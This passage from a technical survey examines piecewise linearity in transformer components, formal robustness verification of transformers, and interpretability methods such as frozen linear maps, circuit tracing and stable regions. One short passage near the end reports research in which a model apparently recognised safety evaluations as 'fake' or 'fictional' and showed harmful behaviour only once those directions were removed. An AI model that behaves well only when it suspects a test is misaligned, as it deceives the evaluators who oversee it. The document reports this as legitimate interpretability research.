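where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit is therefore a product of two functions of the input, Swish(g·x)·(u·x). GeGLU is the same with GELU as the gate.

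The product would break the linear pieces even if the gate were a ReLU. With g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1), a ReLU-gated unit outputs

(x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2²

where x1 + x2 is positive, and 0 elsewhere. The border is still a straight line, but the formula on one side of it is quadratic. Nor does a SwiGLU unit stay within a fixed distance of the ReLU-gated one, since the gap can be as large as 0.28 times |u·x|.

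Recent open-weight models usually use SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* identifies it in Qwen3, and *ArchSpace* (2026) uses it in models based on Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a new family of SwiGLU models with up to 375 billion parameters. Google's Gemma uses a GeGLU gate, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports.

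NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are an exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU, ReLU(z)², and *Training nGPT* (2026) describes this activation as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture. The largest model in the family, introduced in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters.

Like ReLU, squared ReLU is exactly zero for negative inputs, but for large positive inputs it is much further from ReLU than GELU is. Four squared-ReLU units can compute the product of two numbers exactly, because s² = ReLU(s)² + ReLU(−s)² and ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) uses squared ReLU for this reason.

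A network of squared ReLUs still has exact pieces, but they are polynomials, and the borders of later neurons curve. Take the enlarged example network, whose third neuron switches where h1 + h2 = 1, and square the outputs h1 and h2. In the upper quarter only h1 is on, and the border is still the line x1 + x2 = 1. In the right quarter the condition becomes

(x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2x1² + 2x2² = 1,

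which is an arc of a circle with radius 0.71. With ReLU it was the vertical line x1 = 0.5. Each further layer can double the degree of the polynomials, so after ten layers it can reach 1,024. Linear programs can't handle such regions, and they need not be convex.

### Softmax attention

An attention head computes three lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it can see. This gives a score s_j = q·k_j/√d for token j, where d is the length of the key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

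p_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N)), output = p_1v_1 + … + p_Nv_N.

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the head's input. But each score is the product of a query and a key, softmax exponentiates and divides, and the resulting weights multiply the values. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. If x attends to itself and to a token equal to 0, the scores are x² and 0, so the output is x·sigmoid(x²). If we fix the first key at 1 instead, the scores are x and 0, and the output is x·sigmoid(x), so a Swish neuron with pre-activation x is equivalent to a small attention head that takes a weighted average of x and 0.

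Many new models replace most of their softmax layers with "linear attention", so called because the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 such layers among the 93 in Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Removing softmax doesn't bring back linear pieces, because the first head above would then output x·x·x = x³.

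Some models add more products. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gate that multiplies each attention head's output, partly to add nonlinearity. The model also normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which adds another division.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in these models, divides a list by the square root of its mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = x/√((x1² + … + xd²)/d).

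RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns (0.2, 0.6) into about (0.45, 1.34), and gives the same output for (0.4, 1.2) and every other positive multiple of (0.2, 0.6). Models usually then multiply each entry by a learned weight, which is a linear step.

With RMSNorm in front of it, the ReLU version of the example network outputs 0.71 at all of these points. RMSNorm makes the output constant along each ray from the origin, and an affine formula with that property throughout a region must be constant there. The left quarter therefore keeps its formula, f = 2.5, but the other three quarters no longer have an affine formula.

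The borders between the quarters stay in place, because rescaling an input doesn't change the sign of x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. A bias can bend a neuron's border. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation is the first normalised coordinate minus 1 switches on where x1 > |x2|, so its border is a right-angled corner instead of a line. With three inputs, the border is a round cone.

### A single token

Attention preserves piecewise linearity when a token can attend only to itself. The softmax of a single score s is e^s/e^s = 1, so the head outputs the token's value. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) use this in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* to prove that a transformer reading a single token is piecewise linear if its feed-forward blocks are. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, does not change this because it affects only the scores.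 In a model that reads from left to right, the first token always attends only to itself.

The theorem's formulas contain no normalisation, and the exact result holds only without it or with a fixed divisor. In a remark after the proof, Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm isn't affine, but argue that it changes only the length of each representation and leaves it in the region where earlier computations placed it. This is true for existing borders, but RMSNorm makes the formula inside each region non-affine, so later neurons can have curved borders, as the cone shows.

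For models with GELU or SwiGLU, Ma and Wolfinger replace each activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it to within any chosen error on a given dataset. The approximation can need many pieces. Matching GELU to within 0.001 with straight segments of equal width takes about 80 segments between −4 and 4, where ReLU has two. The resulting linear regions are the approximation's, not the original model's, and a small error in the outputs doesn't guarantee a small error in the slopes. Ma and Wolfinger base an interpretability method, the Geometric Lens, on this approximation.

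### Attention that selects only the highest score

Exact pieces also appear if each head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, show that, for fixed keys, the queries that select each token form a power diagram, the same structure that Balestriero and colleagues found in ReLU layers. The centre for token j is its key k_j, and the number to subtract from the squared distance is ‖k_j‖², because

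‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j

is smallest where the score is largest. Some tokens may never win. If the keys are the single numbers 2, 1 and −2, the scores are 2q, q and −2q, and the middle token never has the highest score alone. Within a cell the head outputs a constant, the winner's value, and at a border the output can jump, which a ReLU network's never does.

One head that sees N tokens has at most N cells. Overlaying the cells of H heads can give up to N^H combinations. With 512 tokens, eight heads allow up to 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹, while one large head with the same number of parameters allows 512. For L layers and token lists of length d, Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of linear regions grows in proportion to

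N^(L·min(H, d − 1)).

Their construction uses the same folding idea as deep ReLU networks. Each cell's value shifts part of the input space onto a common box, the feed-forward block stretches the box, and the next layer cuts it up again. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Only one token's list varies, and the keys of the context stay fixed. If the keys vary too, the scores are products and the borders are generally quadratic.
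- The feed-forward blocks use ReLU, and there is no normalisation.
- No region collapses onto a border of the next layer.
- N grows while the other sizes stay fixed, and the weights are the best possible ones for producing regions.

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, let all the tokens vary. They prove that a transformer with highest-score attention can reproduce any maxout network exactly on a bounded set of inputs, using at least three blocks per maxout layer. Attention computes the maximum, and the feed-forward blocks compute the affine functions. This gives a lower bound on the number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. For four tokens of one number each, the bound is 67 regions with three blocks and about 7.9 million with twelve.

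With softmax, the same construction is only approximate. Multiplying the scores by λ shrinks the error in proportion to 1/λ. For the maximum of two numbers, the error is at most 0.28/λ, which is also the largest gap between ReLU and a Swish of sharpness λ. Gu and colleagues still count regions for softmax transformers. They define an architecture as having N regions if it can approximate a piecewise linear function with N regions as closely as desired, so the count can be high even when the network itself has no linear regions.

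Su and Liu state that their count doesn't carry over to softmax, whose output is generally not affine on any open set. The borders where two tokens tie for the highest score stay in the same place, but the token with the highest score need not dominate the output. Among 1,000 tokens with nearly equal scores, the top token gets about 0.1% of the weight, and the output is close to the average of all the values.

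They also bound how far softmax attention is from hard selection. If the winning score leads every other by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ),

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other. With 1,000 tokens, keeping this bound below 1% of D requires a lead of 11.5. At a lead of 3 the bound is about 50 times D, which is no information at all, since an average of the values can never be further than D from the winner's.

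## Verifying transformers and other networks with smooth activations

Branch and bound encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and splits the neurons for which the lines are too loose. A verifier can enclose GELU, exponentials and products in the same way. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes the approximation error because each half is a straight line, but splitting a GELU only reduces the error because the pieces are still curved.

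### Splits that leave a curve

Take the GELU version of the example network, f = 2.5 − GELU(z1) − GELU(z2), on the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. The line between the two ends of the curve lies above it, so GELU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.955. This gives f ≥ 0.59 − x1, which can be as low as −0.41, although the true minimum is 0.55. Splitting at zero, as for ReLU, gives:

| Case | Lower bound on f | Minimum |
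|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.59 − x1 | −0.41 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.55 − 0.52x1 + 0.48x2 | 0.55 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.55 − 1.48x1 − 0.48x2 | −0.41 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − 0.95x2 | 0.55 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 1.95x1 | 0.55 |

The search closes the same three cases as it did for ReLU, partly by luck. The lines are exact only at the ends of each interval, and f happens to be smallest at corners of the square where both pre-activations are at an end of their intervals.

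A less convenient case is a network that computes GELU(z) − GELU(−z) − z + 0.01. Its output is always 0.01, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals z. With ReLU in place of GELU, one split at zero makes both neurons linear and proves this exactly. With GELU, the lines above and below the curve are about w²/10 apart on a piece of width w near zero, so the proved minimum is 0.01 − w²/10, which is positive only if w is below about 0.32. About ten pieces are enough for [−2, 2], because GELU is straighter away from zero and the pieces there can be wider. If the constant is 0.0001, the proof needs about ten times as many pieces. If the constant is zero, no finite number of pieces proves that the output is never negative.

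For a ReLU network, the branch-and-bound search tree is finite, because nothing is left to approximate once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off. With smooth activations, splitting can continue indefinitely, so branch and bound may run forever on a property that only just holds, though it can still prove properties that hold with some margin.

### Products and softmax

An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. Suppose a number x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Neither x − a nor y − c can be negative, so their product can't be negative either, and

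xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

The same argument with b − x and d − y gives xy ≥ dx + by − bd. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weights to suit the property it is checking, as it does with the α slopes for ReLU.

If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the two lower bounds on their product are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At (0, 0) both bounds are −1, while the true product is 0. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. Splitting x's interval at zero halves this error, and splitting y's as well halves it again. The verifier therefore has to choose which input to split as well as where to split it.

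Softmax involves exponentials and a division, and the order of the steps affects the bounds. For example, two scores, s1 and s2, might each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. If a verifier bounds e^(s1) and e^(s1) + e^(s2) separately and then divides, the first token's weight gets bounds of 0.07 and 3.7, although a weight can't exceed 1. The equivalent formula 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)) gives the true range, 0.12 to 0.88.

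### How GenBaB chooses its splits

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. For a GELU whose input can have either sign, GenBaB uses the line joining the curve's endpoints as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. A binary search finds which tangents stay below the curve, and the verifier then optimises which of them to use. In the example network, the tangent at z = −0.75 is horizontal and gives f ≤ 2.84, the exact maximum on the square.

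The search works as follows:

1. Before looking at any particular input, GenBaB builds a table of split points. For each type of function and each pair of limits l and u between −5 and 5, it tries many split points and stores the one that leaves the least total area between the upper and lower lines.
2. It bounds the whole problem without splitting, and stops if that is enough for a proof.
3. Otherwise, it estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the final bound, and picks a neuron with a good score.
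4. It looks up the split point, bounds both halves and discards any half that it has proved. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 on the rest.

The table helps because the middle of an interval can be a poor place to split. For a GELU on [−5, 1], the middle is −2, which leaves nearly the whole bend in the right half. Building the table takes between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model, and the verifier can reuse it for every input. The table takes up 4 megabytes for functions of one number and 800 megabytes for products, which need limits on two numbers.

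The score in step 3 must be quick to compute, because a network can have thousands of candidates. GenBaB has stored linear bounds on every candidate neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a split, it recomputes the lines only for the functions that the neuron feeds into, then substitutes the stored bounds instead of working back through all the earlier layers. The older BaBSR score stops one layer earlier and ignores the remaining linear terms. When one number feeds several functions, GenBaB splits that number's range, which tightens the bounds on all of them. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for example, the cell state feeds both a product and a tanh.

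### Results by type of network

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with changes of up to 1/255 per colour value and a limit of 300 seconds. They removed images that a simple bound could already prove and images for which an attack succeeded, so the results cover only hard cases. A "4 × 100" network has four layers of 100 neurons:

| Network | Instances | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB |
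|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

The sine network improves most, from 4% to 60%, and most of that gain comes from the new score. Splitting in the middle with a version of the BaBSR score proved 9 instances, the new score raised this to 56, and the table of split points added 4 more. On the small GELU network, the same three methods proved 64, 74 and 82 instances, but on the 4 × 500 GELU network the basic method did as well as the full one. Larger input changes are also harder to verify. At 8/255, splitting raised the number of proofs for a 4 × 100 GELU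 network only from 34 to 35.

The transformer results are weaker evidence about splitting smooth functions than they seem, because nearly all the improvement came from splitting ReLUs, the piecewise linear part of the network. These vision transformers have ReLU in their feed-forward blocks, and Shi and colleagues also ran a version that split only the ReLUs. Of 300 instances across the four models they tested, they verified 22 without splitting, 235 with ReLU splits only and 242 with GenBaB. A transformer with GELU or SwiGLU blocks would not have ReLU splits available.

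GenBaB can also verify properties that combine a network with other nonlinear formulas. In one benchmark, a ReLU network outputs a plan for running an electricity grid, and the property is that the plan satisfies physical constraints involving sines, squares and products. GenBaB proved 22 of 23 instances, and the remaining one has a counterexample. Without splitting, it proved 16.

### From sentence classifiers to GPT-2

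Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and others published the first verification method for transformers in 2020, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They derived the linear bounds with the smallest average gap for products, and used them on small classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. They checked whether the label stays the same when the embeddings of one or two words (the lists of numbers that represent them) move within a small ball.

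A year later, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which instead pushes a set through the layers. The set is a zonotope, which contains every point that can be reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. An affine map changes only the centre and the vectors. For a curved function, DeepT uses a linear approximation and adds a new vector to cover the error. On [−2, 2], for example, GELU(z) is within 0.477 of 0.5z + 0.477. In the example network, f is therefore within 0.955 of 1.55 − x1, which gives a lower bound of −0.41, the same as from the linear bounds.

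DeepT extends zonotopes to cover changes measured by Euclidean distance or by the sum of absolute changes. Bonaert and colleagues reported certified radii that were on average 28 times as large as the earlier method's, and they certified classifiers when any word could be replaced by a synonym. On the four vision transformers above, however, DeepT proved only 2 of the 300 hard instances.

Recent work has concentrated on the products inside attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products, one of which starts from quadratic bounds. Specialised bounds can prove more instances even without splitting. On the largest of three attention networks for handwritten digits, bounds that Dennis Wei and others designed for softmax proved 206 of 500 instances, while α,β-CROWN's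 general bounds proved 176. Adding GenBaB's splits to the general bounds raised their total to 232.

The vision transformers in the verification competitions are still tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe two, with two and three layers and three attention heads each. They split a CIFAR-10 image into 4 and 16 patches and correctly classify 60% and 62% of ordinary test images, respectively. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is an affine map once training ends. In 2026, with changes of up to 1/255 and 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. The 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, also used two small vision transformers.

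The largest language model with results of this kind is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's most likely next token stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of an input. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, too many to bound each token's score precisely, so the method builds a zonotope for a limited number of scores and uses a cruder bound on how fast the others can change. At a radius of 0.002, it certified that the most likely token stays the same for 20 of 50 inputs.

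These certificates depend on a safety factor chosen by experiment, so they are not strict proofs. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the inputs, but tests showed that some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the errors the tests found. The method has also certified BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, on inputs of eight tokens.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to enclose the outputs of language models. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, released *ZonoGPT*, a step towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models.

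### Exact answers with sparsemax

Replacing softmax with sparsemax makes the attention weights piecewise linear. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

p_j = max(0, s_j − τ),

where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 0.6 and 0, τ is −0.2 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first score rises to 1 or more, the first token gets all the weight. Each set of tokens with non-zero weights has its own affine formula, so a solver can describe the cases with on/off switches, as it does for ReLU.

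The attention head still contains products, so Brian Hsuan-Cheng Liao, Chih-Hong Cheng and others needed a solver that accepts quadratic constraints as well as switches. In *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2023), they used one to compute the largest safe change for small sparsemax transformers that warn when a car is leaving its lane. They found that the transformers weren't necessarily more robust than ordinary feed-forward networks. The method is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerances, but it requires sparsemax, and today's language models use softmax or linear attention.

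### Shorter proofs from an interpretation

A proof can also use knowledge of how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. In the main setting, a model with one attention head reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number makes this take 64 times as long.

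These models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof based on this explanation can group the inputs by their largest number, their last number and the strongest competitor to the largest, which gives at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. For each combination, the proof bounds how much attention the largest number gets and checks that the copied signal outweighs everything else in the worst case.

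Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. It looks like noise, and most of its effects probably cancel out, but a short proof has to bound the worst case, in which they all add up. The resulting errors grow as the proof combines more parts of the network.

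Later work applied the idea to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 inputs, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful guarantee, which exposed gaps in those explanations. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, bounds a layer of ReLUs by showing that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing a thin rectangle under a curve.

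Unlike a robustness proof, these guarantees cover every input. But in all the cases with a known answer to compare against, researchers could also run the network on every input. Nobody has yet used an explanation to prove something about a language model that direct testing couldn't establish.

### What a property of a language model would have to say

The properties above allow small numerical changes to token embeddings, but a user can only change text. The numbers in GPT-2's token embeddings are typically around 0.1 in size, so a change of 0.002 is far too small to turn one token into another. A certificate at that radius shows that the model is stable under small numerical changes, but it doesn't cover any rewording.

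Some changes to the text don't require a verifier, because one can run the model on every possible changed prompt. Replacing any one token in a 20-token prompt with any other from GPT-2's vocabulary gives about a million prompts. Replacing any two gives about 480 billion. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced with one of eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations.

To cover that many at once, a verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use up to eight neighbours per word. The proof then has to cover every combination, but also points that match no word. If the embeddings of three synonyms are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which may belong to an unrelated word or to none. A failure at that point doesn't show that the network fails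 on real text. In *NLP verification*, Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the safeNLP benchmark, call this mismatch between shapes and meanings the embedding gap.

Substitutions also leave the length of the text unchanged. Inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so one box per position no longer works. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) handles such edits by treating the transformer as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time.

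An attacker may also add text of any length before the part that matters. Xie and Alanwar prove guarantees that hold for any number of repetitions of a passage, even if each copy has different substitutions. Their method applies to Mamba and similar models, which replace attention with a running state. It works because each number in the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step. If the state rotates instead, boxes can fail to bound it tightly. In one example, the true state shrinks by 15% per step while the box around it grows by 20%. On one task, small models of a simpler type than Mamba had over 80% accuracy and kept nearly all their guarantees when the context could be repeated. Mamba itself fell below 78% accuracy in two of three training runs. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

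The output needs a precise description as well. "The next token stays the same" is easy to write as a set of inequalities, but a harmless rewording may change the next token without changing the meaning of the answer. Longer answers are harder still, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) starts from one fixed prompt, follows only the most likely tokens at each step, and checks probabilistic properties of the resulting tree, such as how likely the text is to become biased. A robustness proof instead covers many prompts, but usually only one token of the answer.

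A requirement such as "never gives dangerous instructions" has no formula. A verifier would need a second model to classify the text, and a proof would then guarantee only that this classifier does not flag the text.

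## Interpreting language models by local linear maps and regions

In a ReLU network, the local affine map gives both the exact output at an input and the exact effect of small changes to that input. A transformer has no such map. Its gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't reproduce the output. Holding some of the model's internal values constant gives a linear map that reproduces the output but gets the effect of small changes wrong. Some researchers have used both kinds of map to interpret language models, and others have looked for regions in which a model behaves in roughly the same way.

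### Freezing a model at one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, starts from the fact that each curved step in a typical open-weight model multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input. The method runs the model on a prompt, records these factors and then treats them as constants:

- In RMSNorm, the divisor is constant.
- In attention, the softmax weights are constant, while the values can still vary.
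- In a SwiGLU unit, Swish(g·x)(u·x), the gate Swish(g·x) is constant and u·x can vary. In GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), the factor Φ(z) is constant.

What remains is linear. Many of these models have no biases, so the list of numbers y from which the model predicts the next token is

y = J1x1 + … + Jkxk,

where xi is the embedding of token i and Ji is a matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token gets a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns. Computing them for a prompt of eight tokens takes about ten seconds. The model's weights and predictions don't change.

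Golden applied this to six model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with models up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, so the remaining error comes from rounding.

A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into pairs of one input direction and one output direction, each pair with a strength. In these matrices a few pairs were far stronger than the rest, and many of them corresponded to relevant words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions matched words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some words with no clear link to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B instead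 predicts "Golden", as in the Golden Gate Bridge, which connects Marin County to San Francisco. Its early layers gave unintelligible words, later layers gave words about bridges and then about San Francisco, and "Golden" appeared near the end.

Golden also used a linear map computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer other prompts. With this map mixed into a middle layer, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. There were only three trials, and in one, Gemma 3 12B's output described a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

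### The right value with the wrong slope

The GELU version of the example network shows what freezing does. At (0.2, 0.6) the pre-activations are 0.8 and −0.4, and the values of Φ are 0.788 and 0.345. The frozen map is therefore

f = 2.5 − 0.788(x1 + x2) − 0.345(x1 − x2) = 2.5 − 1.13x1 − 0.44x2.

This gives 2.01, the network's exact output. But the true gradient is (−1.22, −0.82), so the frozen map understates the sensitivity to x2 by about half. If x2 rises by 0.1, f falls by 0.087, while the frozen map predicts a fall of 0.044 and the gradient predicts 0.082. However, the gradient does not reproduce the output, since multiplying it by the input and adding 2.5 gives 1.76 instead of 2.01.

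With ReLU, the factors are 1 and 0 throughout the region. Freezing them changes nothing, and the frozen map is the local affine map.

Golden states that the map is exact only for the prompt that produced it, and that the right map a short distance away would be very different. The later version of the paper therefore calls the model "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear. Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models because their inputs are separate tokens. But explaining a prediction usually involves asking what would happen if a word were different, and another word's embedding is further away than the small changes for which the map already fails.

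Many other linear maps reproduce the same output. For example, a single SwiGLU unit that computes Swish(x1)·x2 outputs 5.28 at the input (2, 3). Freezing the gate gives the map 1.76·x2, while freezing x2 and the sigmoid inside the gate gives 2.64·x1. Both maps equal 5.28 at this input, but the first depends only on x2 and the second only on x1. The tiny error therefore confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence that the map attributes the output to the right words.

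The dominance of a few directions also calls for caution, because a rank-one matrix can reproduce any one output from any one input. The relevant words found among the singular vectors are better evidence, but they come from a handful of prompts. A frozen map holds only at a point, so it gives no evidence about whether regions are more useful than directions.

### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, but it replaces the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, of which one or two hundred are active at a typical token. Each feature computes a linear function of one layer's activations and outputs zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes to the feed-forward output of its own layer and every later one.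 For each prompt, the method adds a correction for whatever the features miss, so the output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly.

Features now affect each other linearly. Suppose two active features have values 2 and 3, and their connections to a later feature have weights 0.5 and −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the later feature's pre-activation is 0.4. Repeating this for every feature produces a graph of contributions from the prompt to the prediction. Researchers then prune the graph, because even a short prompt can have millions of connections.

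The thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, so the resulting network is again piecewise linear. Each combination of active features has its own affine formula, but these formulas describe the replacement rather than the original model.

The replacement model may compute the same output differently from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues test each graph by changing features inside the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but it gave 91.

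In an 18-layer test model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged more with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the frozen divisors are responsible. With a frozen divisor, doubling every number in a list doubles the normalised result, whereas the real RMSNorm would leave it unchanged.

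Without the frozen values and corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. (These excluded tokens that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence.)

The largest gap is that a graph doesn't explain attention. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it acts mainly through the attention weights. Their interventions also kept those weights fixed, so the interventions couldn't reveal such effects.

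These tests support treating features as directions with thresholds. A region would also specify the whole combination of active features, but the tests don't measure whether that information improves predictions.

### Averaging the gradient over many prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use one approximate linear map for all prompts instead of an exact map for each prompt. They point out that the gradient on one prompt combines a model's general tendency to express a concept with its use of that concept in the current context. Their Jacobian lens therefore averages the gradients from a given layer to the final one over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to an activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

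In the GELU example network, the gradients at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.6) are (−1.22, −0.82) and (−1.22, 0.82). Their average, (−1.22, 0), shows the effect of x1 but not the effect of x2, which is large at both points but cancels because its signs are opposite.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to introspect, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In about the first third of the layers, the words the lens produced were mostly uninterpretable. Unless researchers extend it, the lens finds only concepts that match single tokens.

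Gurnee and colleagues then changed the activations along these directions. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Researchers can therefore use one fixed set of directions per layer to reveal and change behaviour across many prompts, without considering regions.

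### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions by watching the output instead of the neurons. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They took two prompts and recorded the last token's list after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by

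A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activations moved.

For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions and the jump as the border between them.

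They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump became sharper as models grew and as training progressed. Untrained models showed almost no jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The regions may follow meaning less closely than the examples suggest. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of passages with the steadiest change always ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common. One pair was a phrase about an old man on a path and a phrase about reading, both ending in "a". After one layer, an activation still depends heavily on its own token, so this test may mostly detect whether the last tokens match.

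Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with the activation regions that the polytope lens uses by counting the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose signs differed between the two ends of the path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates differed, while the output jumped only once. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes, though they call the evidence indirect. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a change of sign doesn't mark the border of an exact linear region.

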